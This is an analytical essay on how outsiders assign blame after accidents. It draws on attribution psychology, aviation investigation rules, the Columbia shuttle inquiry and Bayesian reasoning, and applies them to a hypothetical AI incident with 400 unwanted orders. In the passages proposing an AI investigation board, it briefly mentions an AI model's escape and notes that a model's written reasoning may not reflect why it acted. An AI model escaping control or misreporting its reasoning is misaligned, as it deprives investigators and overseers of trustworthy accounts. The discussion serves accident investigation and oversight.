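When a company does badly, outsiders often look for an explanation in its leader. James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich studied this tendency in *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), comparing press interest in leadership with business performance and running experiments in which people explained a company's results. People gave leaders the most weight when results were extreme, whether good or bad. An accident at an AI developer is an extreme result, so outsiders are likely to look first at the chief executive.

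People who blame a chief executive are sometimes right. In *The Illusion of Leadership* (2001), Roberto Weber and colleagues studied a case where they knew the real cause, which was group size. Volunteers played a game in which everyone earns most by making the same ambitious choice, but one cautious player can spoil the result for all. Small groups usually succeed at this game and large groups usually fail. After a few rounds, the researchers picked one player at random to urge the others on. The small groups did well and the large ones badly, as expected, but the players attributed the difference to how good their leaders were. A head of safety who must get a dozen teams to agree before a launch has a job like that of the large group's leader, and may get the same undeserved blame.

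Some observers focus on the organization rather than an individual. *Culture and the Construal of Agency* (Menon et al., 1999) compared how American and Japanese newspapers covered "rogue traders", whose unauthorized deals lost their employers fortunes. The American papers wrote more about the trader, and the Japanese papers more about the organization. Readers of the American coverage may therefore overlook a bank that never checked its traders, while readers of the Japanese coverage may overlook a trader who deceived an adequate system of checks.

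### Knowing how it ended

Secrecy seldom hides a serious accident for long, so nearly everyone who judges the people involved already knows the outcome. This produces hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, compared with about 57% among those told that the British had won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked readers to answer as if they did not know the result, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

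The effect is reliable but not large. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies in 2004 and found a small to moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people in 2021 and found a larger effect of about 0.6. In the case of the 400 orders, hindsight makes the warning about the backup address look alarming. The executive may have received it among thirty other warnings that came to nothing, but observers can't see those because they are also in the sealed file.

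Outcome bias is a related mistake in judging how good a decision was, rather than how likely a result was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to operate on a man with heart disease. People rated the same decision as worse if the patient died, though most said the outcome should not matter. Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in 2023 and found an effect of about 0.77 standard deviations, much larger than in the original. The effect appeared even among people who said they should ignore outcomes.

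Judging a decision by its outcome can be reasonable when the facts behind it are hidden. Baron and Hershey told their readers everything the surgeon knew, so the patient's death was no further evidence about the quality of the decision. But an outsider who cannot see what an executive knew can learn something from the outcome, because bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. The 400 orders are therefore some evidence that someone decided badly. How strong that evidence is depends on how often careful companies have similar accidents, which outsiders seldom know.

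### How much of this is really an error?

Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006) to test the claim that people explain their own conduct by circumstances and other people's by character. The average difference was almost nothing, between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations depending on the measure. Textbooks often pair this claim with the fundamental attribution error, but Malle's result doesn't refute that error, which concerns whether observers' conclusions fit the evidence, not whether actors share them. An engineer and an outsider could agree that the engineer was careless, and both could be wrong. Malle did find the claimed difference for bad events, and the reverse for good ones. Employees explaining an accident may therefore stress their circumstances partly to protect themselves.

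Other critics doubt that the classic experiments show an error. In the quiz game, someone who can write ten hard questions probably does know a lot. *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist* argues that observers' judgments in the game are reasonable. Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, suggest that contestants praise the questioner out of modesty, but this cannot explain the observers' ratings, because observers were not rating themselves. Russell describes a study in which people rated the questioner and the contestant almost equally on subjects the quiz had not covered, which suggests that they did not conclude from the quiz that the questioner was brilliant overall.

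Participants may also be trying to help the researcher. In a 1984 essay experiment that Russell discusses, 63% of those who had read an assigned essay said it was useless for judging the writer's attitude, yet as a group they still inferred an attitude from it. They may have assumed that a researcher would not give them worthless information. Newspaper readers may make the same assumption when an article about an accident names the engineer on call.

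John Sabini, Michael Siepmann and Julia Stein raised a deeper objection in 2001 by questioning the distinction between character and circumstances. A student who writes a pro-Castro essay on instructions may be giving in to pressure, but may equally be showing a strong wish to please authority. On this view, the experiments show that observers choose the wrong trait, not that they are wrong to choose a trait over a situation. This affects blame because an explanation that cites circumstances can also reveal character. "The executive postponed the repair because of the launch date" sounds like an excuse, but it also implies that the executive cared more about the date than about the warning.

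Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that partial allowance for circumstances is often correct. Pressure rarely makes everyone act alike. In Sherman's study, for example, more than 30% of the students whom the researchers told to write the essay did not comply. Those who did comply were therefore somewhat more likely than average to agree with it. Walker and colleagues express this in a simple model:

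log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*

Here *a* is the probability that a person acts in a certain way, *s* is the push from the situation, and *d* is the push from the person's disposition. A person with *d* = 1 and no push from the situation acts 73% of the time. Unless *s* is enormous, *d* makes some difference, so the act is still some evidence of the person's disposition. Walker and colleagues build on an earlier study by Michael Morris and Richard Larrick, which repeated the Castro experiment and also asked people how likely a writer was to obey the instruction. People's judgments of the writer followed logically from their own answers.

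This is a good defence of people's logic but a weaker defence of their conclusions, because someone who reasons correctly from a false belief about how easily people refuse orders will still blame the wrong person. Gilbert and Malone add that the experiments cannot show how common the error is in everyday life, since psychologists deliberately choose situations that affect behaviour more than people expect. Observers sometimes overestimate pressure too. In a 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland, supervisors who had watched a worker closely attributed too much of the worker's honesty to the surveillance.

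It can be reasonable to infer character from conduct. The inference is strongest when someone acted freely, or did the same thing under very different pressures. If the executive had postponed safety repairs in three jobs, with and without a launch coming, launch pressure would explain little. A single postponement whose reasons are confidential is much weaker evidence of character.

### Does secrecy push blame toward people?

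Observers already give too little weight to people's circumstances, and keeping records confidential mostly hides those circumstances. The experiments therefore suggest that secrecy would lead observers to blame individuals more than they deserve.

The files that record people's orders and objections can also contain evidence of guilt, so secrecy can protect a reckless person as well as expose a careful one to blame. For example, outsiders who haven't seen the warning about the backup address have no particular reason to blame the executive.

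Laboratory experiments support the claim that observers blame character well, though critics have doubts. But in most of those experiments, the researchers told people about the constraint on the person they were judging. An outsider who can't see a confidential file doesn't know whether there was a constraint, so even a perfectly rational observer would have to guess.

Walker and colleagues' model separates the guess from the error. Suppose half of all executives are careless (*d* = 1) and half are careful (*d* = −1), and heavy pressure from above to meet a launch date adds 3 to the push towards postponing a repair. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact size.

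| Pressure on the executive | Careless executives who postpone | Careful executives who postpone | Chance that one who postponed is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be absent | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Known to be heavy | 98% | 88% | 53% |
| Unknown, with even odds of each | 86% | 57% | 60% |

A rational observer who could read the files would put the probability of carelessness at 53% for an executive who postponed the repair under heavy pressure, and at 73% for one who postponed it under no pressure. Without the files, the same observer would put it at 60% for both. Secrecy therefore hurts the first executive and helps the second, which makes the rational observer less accurate but no harsher overall. Observers are biased when they assume that pressure they cannot see did not exist, and so put the probability at 73% for both.

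Gilbert and Malone think that failing to notice circumstances may be the main cause of the correspondence bias, and they quote the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's remark that "if we do not know why a person acts as he does", we attribute the behaviour to the person. Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller found evidence on the other side in 1990. People who suspected a writer of ulterior motives were much less willing to take the writer's words at face value. A company's secrecy might make observers similarly suspicious, but that suspicion could easily turn into a different judgment of character, that the company's leaders must be hiding something shameful.

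Secrecy therefore probably increases unfair blame for people whose acts are visible but whose reasons are not, such as the engineer who made the switch or a chief executive who signed a document. It probably also reduces deserved blame for people whose acts are hidden. Both effects are still predictions, because none of the experiments above compared observers who could read a company's files with observers who could not.

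### When "the system failed" is an excuse

People who know about the fundamental attribution error can overcorrect. They may hear that an accident had "systemic causes", find this explanation more sophisticated, and stop asking who built the system.

Gilbert and Malone explain that allowing for circumstances makes sense only if the circumstances are independent of the person. Psychologists ensure this in experiments by assigning people to situations at random. Outside the laboratory, people choose many of their situations and create others, so the situation is itself evidence about them. A cautious person may become a banker because banking rewards caution, so it would be silly to conclude that the banker's caution comes only from the job.

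The same launch date can thus excuse the engineer, who had no say in it, and incriminate the executive, if the executive chose it knowing that it left no time for repairs. Citing the deadline would then only shift the question of blame to the executive's decision a few weeks earlier. This is the psychological side of Thompson's point about design responsibility, so concluding that "the system failed" should not end the inquiry into who could have changed it.

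Secrecy makes it easier for senior staff to use their circumstances as an excuse, because they usually have the most influence over what the company publishes and can describe their own constraints in a public statement. The engineer may need permission to mention the written instructions at all. Outsiders may then hear plenty about the constraints on senior staff but nothing about those on the engineer, who had the least choice.

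A company's culture is a circumstance for a new employee, but using it to explain the actions of the company as a whole is closer to a judgment of character. Menon and colleagues likewise treated the Japanese newspapers' emphasis on organizations as a focus on the dispositions of groups instead of individuals. Explaining an accident by a reckless culture is also circular if the accident is the only evidence of that culture.

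A claim about culture is useful when it identifies practices that someone could check, such as promoting managers who launched on time despite failed tests. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance", in which staff gradually come to accept departures from the rules as normal, can be checked because it predicts a record of earlier exceptions. An allegation about "internal culture", like the one OpenAI faced in 2026, needs the same kind of evidence. Even then, the evidence would not settle who created the culture and who merely worked in it.

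### What reduces the error

For *Accountability* (1985), Philip Tetlock gave people essays for or against affirmative action and told some of them that the writer had not chosen the side. Participants who learned before reading that they would have to justify their impressions of the writer to someone else made much better allowance for the writer's lack of choice. Those who learned this only after reading did no better than people who did not expect to justify their impressions. Accountability apparently changed how people took in the evidence but could not correct an impression they had already formed.

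The kind of accountability also matters. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that people think more carefully when they must answer to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and how they reached their view, and has not revealed its own opinion. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it. An analyst whose readers already despise a company, or whose funder admires it, may feel very accountable and become less fair.

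The order of information also matters in the quiz game. Russell reports a 1985 experiment by Martin Davies in which people who knew from the start that the researcher had supplied the questions did not overrate the questioner. People who learned this after the quiz still overrated the questioner, though less strongly. In a later study by Harry Hui and colleagues, telling people afterwards made no difference. They changed their minds only when they heard that the contestant had beaten the questioner on another test. A correction published months after a news story may fail for the same reason, even if every reader sees it.

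Asking about the situation first can help. Gilbert and Malone describe work by Douglas Krull in which people who set out to understand a situation, instead of the person in it, began with the situation and corrected for personality afterwards. When distracted, they blamed the situation too much. An analyst could therefore start by asking what would have made a careful engineer throw the switch, and separately what a careless one would have done, before deciding which is more likely. *Correspondence Bias*, a paper on measuring and correcting the error of blaming character too much, found that making information about the situation easier to process improved the judgments of the people most prone to the error. For an accident, a timeline that shows each person's orders and deadlines beside their acts might do this.

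Having been in the same position seems to help observers less than one might expect. Jones and Harris had some students write an assigned essay before judging someone else's, and this did not make them more lenient. Similarly, experience may not keep former engineers who write about accidents from wrongly blaming character.

All these remedies help people use what they already know about the circumstances. Tetlock had told his participants that the writer had no choice. An analyst who has to justify a verdict on the executive will probably think harder about launch dates and competing warnings, but thinking harder won't reveal whether the board had refused to pay for the repair.

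## How accident investigators obtain evidence and trace causes

An air accident investigator can demand a company's board minutes to find out whether the board refused to pay for a repair, but outsiders judging an AI developer usually can't demand such records. An investigator who has every document still has to decide how far back from the accident to look for causes, and where they stop affects who appears responsible.

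### A crash inquiry, step by step

Most countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. Paragraph 3.1 makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability (quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, 2022).

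The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) sets out the steps. The lead country notifies the other countries entitled to take part, such as the one where the manufacturer is based, and appoints an investigator-in-charge. The other countries send representatives with technical advisers. The investigators issue a preliminary report of the facts within 30 days and later circulate a draft final report for comment. They should publish the final report within a year, or else an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash. A country with a special interest, for example because its citizens died, can also send an expert. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, this expert may visit the scene and see the facts that the lead country releases.

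Annex 13 requires the investigating authority to be independent. In the United States that authority is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress separated from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s. The separation matters because the department's Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and licenses pilots, may have contributed to a crash. The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, enter premises and have wreckage tested. It cannot fine anyone or make an airline change its procedures. If the Attorney General decides, after consulting the NTSB's chair, that a crash may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead.

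The NTSB's staff of a few hundred cannot include an expert on every engine and autopilot, so it brings in the airline, the manufacturers and often the unions as "parties" that supply specialists. NTSB's *The Party System* explains the limits on them. Parties cannot send lawyers or anyone involved in litigation, and the people they send report to the NTSB. The chair of each specialist group writes a factual report, which the parties check before it goes into a public docket. The parties can then submit their own proposed findings, which are also public, but they take no part in the analysis and cannot speak to the board's members at the public meeting on the final report.

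Organizations that take part in an NTSB investigation give up some legal protection. The NTSB has party representatives sign a form promising that, in civil suits arising from the accident, neither they nor their organization will claim privilege for information they received through the investigation. An AI developer under the same rule could still claim privilege for its lawyers' advice, but not for what its engineers learned while helping investigators.

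Other rules protect evidence that people might stop creating if anyone could use it. Pilots would talk less freely in the cockpit if their last words might be broadcast on television, so American law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit audio. The agency publishes only the relevant parts of the transcript. Alan Armstrong Law explains that a judge who has read the whole transcript in private may let a litigant see more if a fair trial requires it.

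Annex 13 restricts the use of witness statements outside the investigation, unless the responsible authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the harm to future inquiries. The NTSB protects witnesses less than this rule suggests, since it often publishes their interviews in the docket. An investigator of the space shuttle Columbia's loss recalled in an interview with Hofacker (*Lessons from Columbia*, 2023) that military inquiries offered witnesses confidentiality and civilian ones did not.

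Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB accident report from being "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* applies this bar to the report that contains the board's determinations, including the probable cause. Litigants can still use the investigators' separate factual reports.

### What the bargain buys, and who objects

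Together these rules create a bargain in which companies and their employees disclose what they know, and investigators publish findings that do not assign blame. The usual phrase, "no-blame investigation", overstates the protection, because nobody gets immunity. Victims can sue with the help of their own experts, and the regulator can take away a pilot's licence. The NTSB also says plainly what people did wrong. Its statements of probable cause often cite a crew's failure to follow a procedure, which is a finding about causal responsibility and perhaps role responsibility, but not about culpability.

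The bar on using reports in court can help the companies more than the witnesses. After a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, the plaintiffs wanted to use the NTSB's report to support claims that included punitive damages. United and General Electric, which had made the engines, asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois to exclude it (*In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, 1991). The distinction between a report's facts and its conclusions does not always make the facts usable in court. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible, but the judge struck out the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. An injured person may therefore have to pay an expert to establish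 again what a public agency has already found.

Salon (1999) reported that critics of the party system thought the NTSB relied too much on potential defendants for information and did too little to make them disclose whatever might incriminate them. Defenders replied that every party had a conflict of interest, so the conflicts balanced out. This is a good reply when the parties' interests are opposed, since an airline has reason to point out a faulty engine and the engine's maker has reason to point out bad maintenance. But it is unconvincing when all of them would rather blame a dead pilot, or when only one of them understands the part that broke.

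The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, had commissioned the research organization RAND to study the problem. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) recommended strengthening the party process rather than abolishing it, and said the NTSB should make broader statements of causation. Broader statements would help with attribution, because a single probable cause tends to identify whoever acted last.

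Families may also reasonably want someone held accountable for a death, and safety recommendations don't do that. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) says that any proceedings to apportion blame must be separate from the safety investigation. This arrangement works only if someone holds those proceedings and they can obtain enough evidence without taking it from the safety investigation.

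Prosecutors often want the same evidence as safety investigators at the same time. After a Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, French magistrates ran a criminal inquiry alongside the safety investigation, and British investigators complained that it seriously impeded their work. A French court convicted Continental Airlines of involuntary manslaughter in 2010 over a metal strip that one of its aircraft had dropped on the runway, but an appeal court overturned the conviction in 2012. After meetings between 2008 and 2010, concern about such conflicts led ICAO to set up a task force to propose better protection for safety information.

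After an aircraft crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people, the police wanted the investigators' material. In 2016 the English High Court gave them film from cameras in the cockpit but not the pilot's statements to the investigators, because pilots might stop talking to investigators if the police could use what they said. This was a sensible way to divide the evidence, since the film would have existed without any inquiry, while the pilot made the statements only because the investigators asked for them.

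### Three ways to trace a cause

Once investigators have the evidence, they need a model of how accidents happen. The best-known is British psychologist James Reason's layered-defences model, often called the Swiss cheese model. Reason pictured an organization's defences as slices of cheese with holes in them, where an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, the slips and violations of people working directly with the system. Others are latent conditions, such as understaffing or an unworkable procedure, which may go unnoticed for years.

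In the case of the 400 orders, the engineer's switch to the live system was the active failure. The wrong address in the written instructions and the missing check before each test were latent conditions. Investigators using Reason's model ask which defences managers weakened or failed to repair, and why the regulators' layer, the last one outside the company, also had a hole. But the model explains little about why the holes occurred together. They may share a cause, for example if one launch date led staff to skip the check and the executive to postpone the repair.

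In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that pressure to save money and effort pushes everyone in an organization towards the limits of safe operation. He argued that each person makes an adjustment that is sensible locally, but nobody sees how the adjustments add up. Rasmussen and Inge Svedung developed a chart called an AcciMap to show this. It has six levels, from top to bottom: government, regulators, company management, operational management, the events themselves, and the equipment and surroundings. Investigators draw lines between decisions at different levels to show how they are connected.

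An AcciMap of the 400 orders would put the launch date at the level of company management, with lines to the postponed repair and the skipped check. A regulator that never asked how developers separate tests from live systems might appear above it. Investigators using the method examine what pressures managers passed down and what pressures regulators created or failed to resist. The chart does not show how strong the evidence for each line is, so a guess about investors can look as well supported as a log entry.

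Nancy Leveson, an American engineer, treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens because the controls on a system failed to keep it within safe limits, which can occur even if every component works as designed. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the investigation method based on STAMP. Investigators first establish the events and the hazard, then map who was supposed to control what, from the operator up to the legislature. They ask what each controller had a duty to do, what it did, what it believed about the situation, and why its action seemed right at the time. They then look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, and recommend changes.

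An investigator using CAST would ask whether the executive believed that the backup address was dangerous, and what reports had led to that belief. The investigator would ask the same things about a regulator, including whether it received any information that could have shown its rules were failing. This makes CAST fairer than the other methods to people who acted on bad information, but also the hardest for outsiders to use, because they seldom know what the people in charge believed.

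None of the three methods measures blame. They can also spread causes so widely that no one's actions seem to stand out, and Reason himself came to think that investigators might be looking too far from the accident for causes. After the chart is finished, someone still has to ask Thompson's question about who designed the faulty process or could have changed it.

### Where an inquiry stops

A causal chain has no natural starting point. An executive might postpone a repair to meet a launch date, which the board chose because a rival's success had made investors impatient. Investigators have to stop tracing causes somewhere, and their reason for stopping is called a stop rule.

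Rasmussen's *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) describes three common reasons investigators stop tracing causes. They run out of information, they reach a familiar kind of abnormal event that seems to explain the accident, or they reach something they know how to fix. "The engineer switched to the wrong address" fits all three. It is in the supplier's records, it looks like ordinary human error, and more training seems to be a cure.

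When records are sealed, the most misleading reason to stop tracing causes is a lack of information, because the last person named in the available documents can look like the origin of the accident. An analyst should therefore say whether the account stops because the explanation is complete or because the evidence ran out, since readers can't tell which from a statement like "the cause was the engineer's error."

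In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel studied eight Swedish investigation manuals to see how models guide investigators. All eight were based on a complex but basically linear chain of causes, and they generally listed people, technology, organization and information as factors to consider. The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of their model, and that these causes then become the list of things to fix. This is plausible, but the evidence came from the manuals' instructions, and the researchers did not compare the findings of teams given different models.

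In a second study, published in 2010, the same researchers interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators and found that many inquiries stopped at causes for which a remedy was already available. Stopping there is sensible for an investigator with a small budget who wants to prevent the next accident, but it biases attribution, because retraining an engineer is nearly always easier than changing how a board sets deadlines. A report may therefore recommend retraining because that was what the investigators could change, even if others were more responsible for the accident.

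### From foam to management: the Columbia inquiry

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the loss to a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and knocked a hole in the left wing. When Columbia returned to the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure. The board was convinced that the shuttle programme's management was as much a cause as the foam.

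The board could hardly have reached that conclusion on NASA's original terms, because NASA had created the board and written its charter through its own contingency plan. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Investigation* (2003), an appendix to the report, explains that members had the charter rewritten to give them their own staff, budget and records. NASA locked the doors of mission control while staff there copied the data and gave statements, and it put other facilities under guard. The board later had senior managers of the flight removed from supporting the investigation. It still relied on about 400 NASA engineers, much as the NTSB relies on parties, but its own team decided which of their analyses needed checking.

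The board also offered witnesses confidentiality. It reasoned that people who had made mistakes, or knew of other people's, would be afraid of losing their jobs or being prosecuted. Witnesses did not speak under oath, but they signed the transcripts to confirm their accuracy. Only the 13 board members and a few staff could read the transcripts. Congress could see everything else in the board's files, but needed a special agreement to see the confidential statements. The board promised to tell NASA and Congress if it found evidence of crime or wilful negligence, and left it to them to hold individuals accountable.

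Early on, the board thought the accident was unlikely to be a random event, and it extended its inquiry to NASA's history, budgets and culture. It consulted Diane Vaughan and other specialists on organizations, and a researcher briefed it on hindsight bias. It looked for an organizational cause and found one, as Lundberg and colleagues would have predicted. But the finding is more than a product of the model the board started with, because the board had expected to see a vigorous safety organization at NASA and was surprised not to. It also found many earlier exceptions to the rules, as Vaughan's "normalization of deviance" predicts.

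The causal chain starts with those exceptions. NASA required that the tank not shed foam, but it did so flight after flight, and managers came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket. For the first time, managers did not classify such a loss as an in-flight anomaly, and they let two more missions launch before the explanation was due. They also faced a headquarters deadline of 19 February 2004 to launch a section of the International Space Station, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack left.

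The day after Columbia's launch, engineers saw on film that foam had struck the shuttle. A team estimated the damage with a mathematical model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces used to test the model. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the protective tiles. The team discounted this prediction because Crater usually overestimated damage.

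Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and three requests went to managers by different routes. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. The managers she asked knew of none, and NASA cancelled the request. She never asked the engineers who were analysing the damage whether the request was theirs, and later said publicly that she had not known they wanted pictures.

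Those engineers took the cancellation as a refusal. They believed they now had to show a "mandatory" need for pictures, which they could not do without the pictures. Rodney Rocha, who co-led the team with a contractor's engineer, wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it. On 24 January the managers heard a brief summary of the analysis and accepted that the strike was not a safety problem.

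### The same chain without the interviews

The fairest way to test what the board could have found if the witnesses had refused to talk is to exclude everything people told it after the accident and keep the physical evidence, e-mails, logs and meeting records. All the statements have to be excluded because the board's account of the flight doesn't mark which ones were confidential.

| Link in the chain | What still supports it | What the interviews added |
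|---|---|---|
| Foam broke the wing | Film, sensor readings, debris and impact tests | Little |
| Managers had come to accept foam strikes | Reviews, hazard reports and an e-mail in which Ham called the earlier reasoning "lousy" | Little |
| The schedule affected decisions | Briefing charts, and a countdown screensaver that headquarters sent out | Workers' belief that the pressure could be affecting judgment |
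| The damage estimate was unreliable | Crater's known limits and the team's slides | The analyst's own doubts about using it |
| Managers stopped the request for pictures | Logs and e-mails | Some of who asked whom |
| Engineers thought they had lost the argument | An e-mail saying that managers wanted no outside pictures, and Rocha's unsent reply | What "mandatory" meant to them, and why Rocha held back |
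| Fear kept engineers quiet | Tests that some ran after hours instead of through normal channels | That they expected ridicule for dissenting |

With only the documents, an outsider could still establish the physical cause and the managers' decision, but would mostly lose the board's explanation of why worried engineers did not insist. The outsider would see that Rocha wrote a damning e-mail and kept it to himself, then the next day declined a colleague's offer to pursue the pictures through another channel. Managers said afterwards that engineers with a safety concern had an obligation to speak up. On the documents alone, this sounds like a strong defence, and Rocha looks timid.

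He explained that he did not want to jump the chain of command, and that managers had already decided and would not change their minds without better data. Other members of the team said that colleagues and managers might ridicule them for raising contrary views. If this is true, much of the responsibility for their silence belongs to the people who ran the meetings. Without the circumstances described in the interviews, his conduct would look like a fault of character.

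Interviews are also imperfect evidence. An engineer who failed to insist has a motive to remember being afraid, and the public cannot check confidential transcripts. The board could sometimes test interviews against other evidence. Senior managers denied that the launch date had put undue pressure on anyone, while workers said it had, and the briefing charts supported the workers' account. Even so, the board concluded only that the schedule "may well have subtly influenced" how managers treated the foam. The board had less independent evidence that fear of ridicule held engineers back, though tapes of the meetings did show Ham hurrying towards the conclusion that there was no safety problem. Fear of ridicule is a probable link in the causal chain, but a weaker one than those that rest on logs.

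The board gave an organizational explanation without excusing individuals. Spaceflight Now quotes it as writing that "individuals always must assume responsibility for their actions", but that retirements and transfers alone would not solve NASA's problems. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that Harold Gehman, the chairman, described the organizational cause as the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances". His description identifies a failure of role responsibility but does not settle how much blame Ham or anyone else deserved.

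### An investigation body for AI

The closest American precedent for an AI accident board is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 and modelled partly on the NTSB. It brought together officials and industry experts to study major cyber intrusions. It had no power to subpoena evidence, but in 2024 it still concluded that Microsoft should have prevented Chinese hackers from reading American officials' e-mail. The Department of Homeland Security could disband the board at will, and dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were examining Chinese attacks on telephone companies. The NTSB is more secure because Congress created it by statute.

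Recent proposals for AI have focused more on the evidence investigators need than on the power to obtain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, lists what an investigator would need after an AI agent caused harm: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper proposes that developers and the businesses that deploy agents keep this material and give it to investigators on request. It sorts causes into features of the system, features of its surroundings, and errors in how the agent understood its task. This approach would help explain the 400 orders up to the point where the model trusted the address, but an investigator would also need a method like CAST to explain why the executive postponed the repair.

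The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked agencies to add AI to the government's existing playbooks for responding to cyber incidents. A response team tries to contain the damage and restore service. It may have no reason to ask who set the launch date, and in its hurry it may destroy evidence of this. Similarly, a regulator can learn of a failure through incident-reporting laws without anyone being assigned to find out why it happened.

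For now, outside reviewers of AI companies depend on the companies' consent. METR's six days at OpenAI in 2026 happened only because the company agreed. In METR's review of Anthropic's research, Anthropic could also remove confidential passages before publication. An aircraft manufacturer has less control over an NTSB inquiry. It can correct factual errors and publish its own view of the cause, but it cannot refuse a subpoena just because the answer would help a competitor.

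An AI board could copy several of the NTSB's rules without much difficulty. It could keep companies' lawyers out of the technical work, let developers check the facts but not join the analysis, and publish a docket before its conclusions. It could also protect interviews, as the Columbia board did, and treat logs differently from statements, as the Shoreham judgment did. A ban on using its report in damages suits would need more thought. Air crash victims can call on experienced lawyers and experts, but a small supplier with 400 unwanted orders might have no way to prove what the model did without the report.

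Security secrets are harder to handle under the aviation approach. Investigators can lay out an aircraft's wreckage in a hangar, and publishing the weak point usually makes other aircraft safer, whereas the details of an AI model's escape could help attackers. The board might therefore publish the chain of decisions and show the technical details only to vetted readers. That would be enough for most judgments about managers, but outside engineers could not check the physical causes, which were the part of the Columbia inquiry that anyone could best verify.

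The party system would be harder to apply to AI because there are few leading developers. A plane crash usually involves an airline, an aircraft manufacturer and an engine manufacturer, each with specialists who can notice when the others are being evasive. In an AI accident, one developer may own the model, the test, the logs and the monitoring software, and employ every witness. The experts best able to challenge its account work for rivals, which would like to learn its secrets and might welcome damage to its reputation. Confidentiality also protects witnesses less when only a handful of people attended a meeting, since they are easier to identify. A board would need its own technical staff, and probably experts from universities or government laboratories, to provide the scrutiny that opposing parties provide in aviation.

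AI systems also have no standard equivalent of a flight recorder. Regulators require airliners to carry recorders that survive a crash and store a standard set of data, but AI developers decide for themselves much of what to log and how long to keep it. A model's written reasoning may not be a reliable account of why it acted. Unlike air investigators, however, AI investigators could rebuild the test and run the same model through it hundreds of times, changing the written instructions or the backup address to see which made the difference. They would need the exact version of the model and a copy of the environment it ran in, and a developer with no duty to preserve them may have replaced both before investigators request them.

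## What can be inferred from silence, refusal and selective leaks

In the case of the 400 orders, a journalist asks the developer whether anyone had warned its executive about the backup address, and the company declines to answer. The refusal is nearly a confession only if companies with nothing to hide usually answer such questions, though many readers would treat it as one.

### How much a refusal is worth

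Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows why. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 30% chance that an executive received a warning, which makes the odds 30/70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that the company would refuse to answer 95% of the time if the executive had been warned, and 80% of the time if not, because its lawyers advise it to say nothing while anyone might sue. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives new odds of about 0.51, so the refusal raises the probability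 of a warning from 30% to about 34%.

If an unwarned company would refuse only 30% of the time, the same refusal raises the probability that the company was warned to about 58%. Both calculations assume that a warned company refuses equally often. The results differ because of how often an unwarned company would refuse, which accusers seldom try to find out.

An analyst can roughly estimate how much to infer from a company's silence by looking at how it responds when a truthful answer would be harmless, or at how often other companies refused to comment on accusations that later proved false. A refusal to say who knew about the danger is more informative from a company that discusses every other detail of the accident than from one that never comments on anything.

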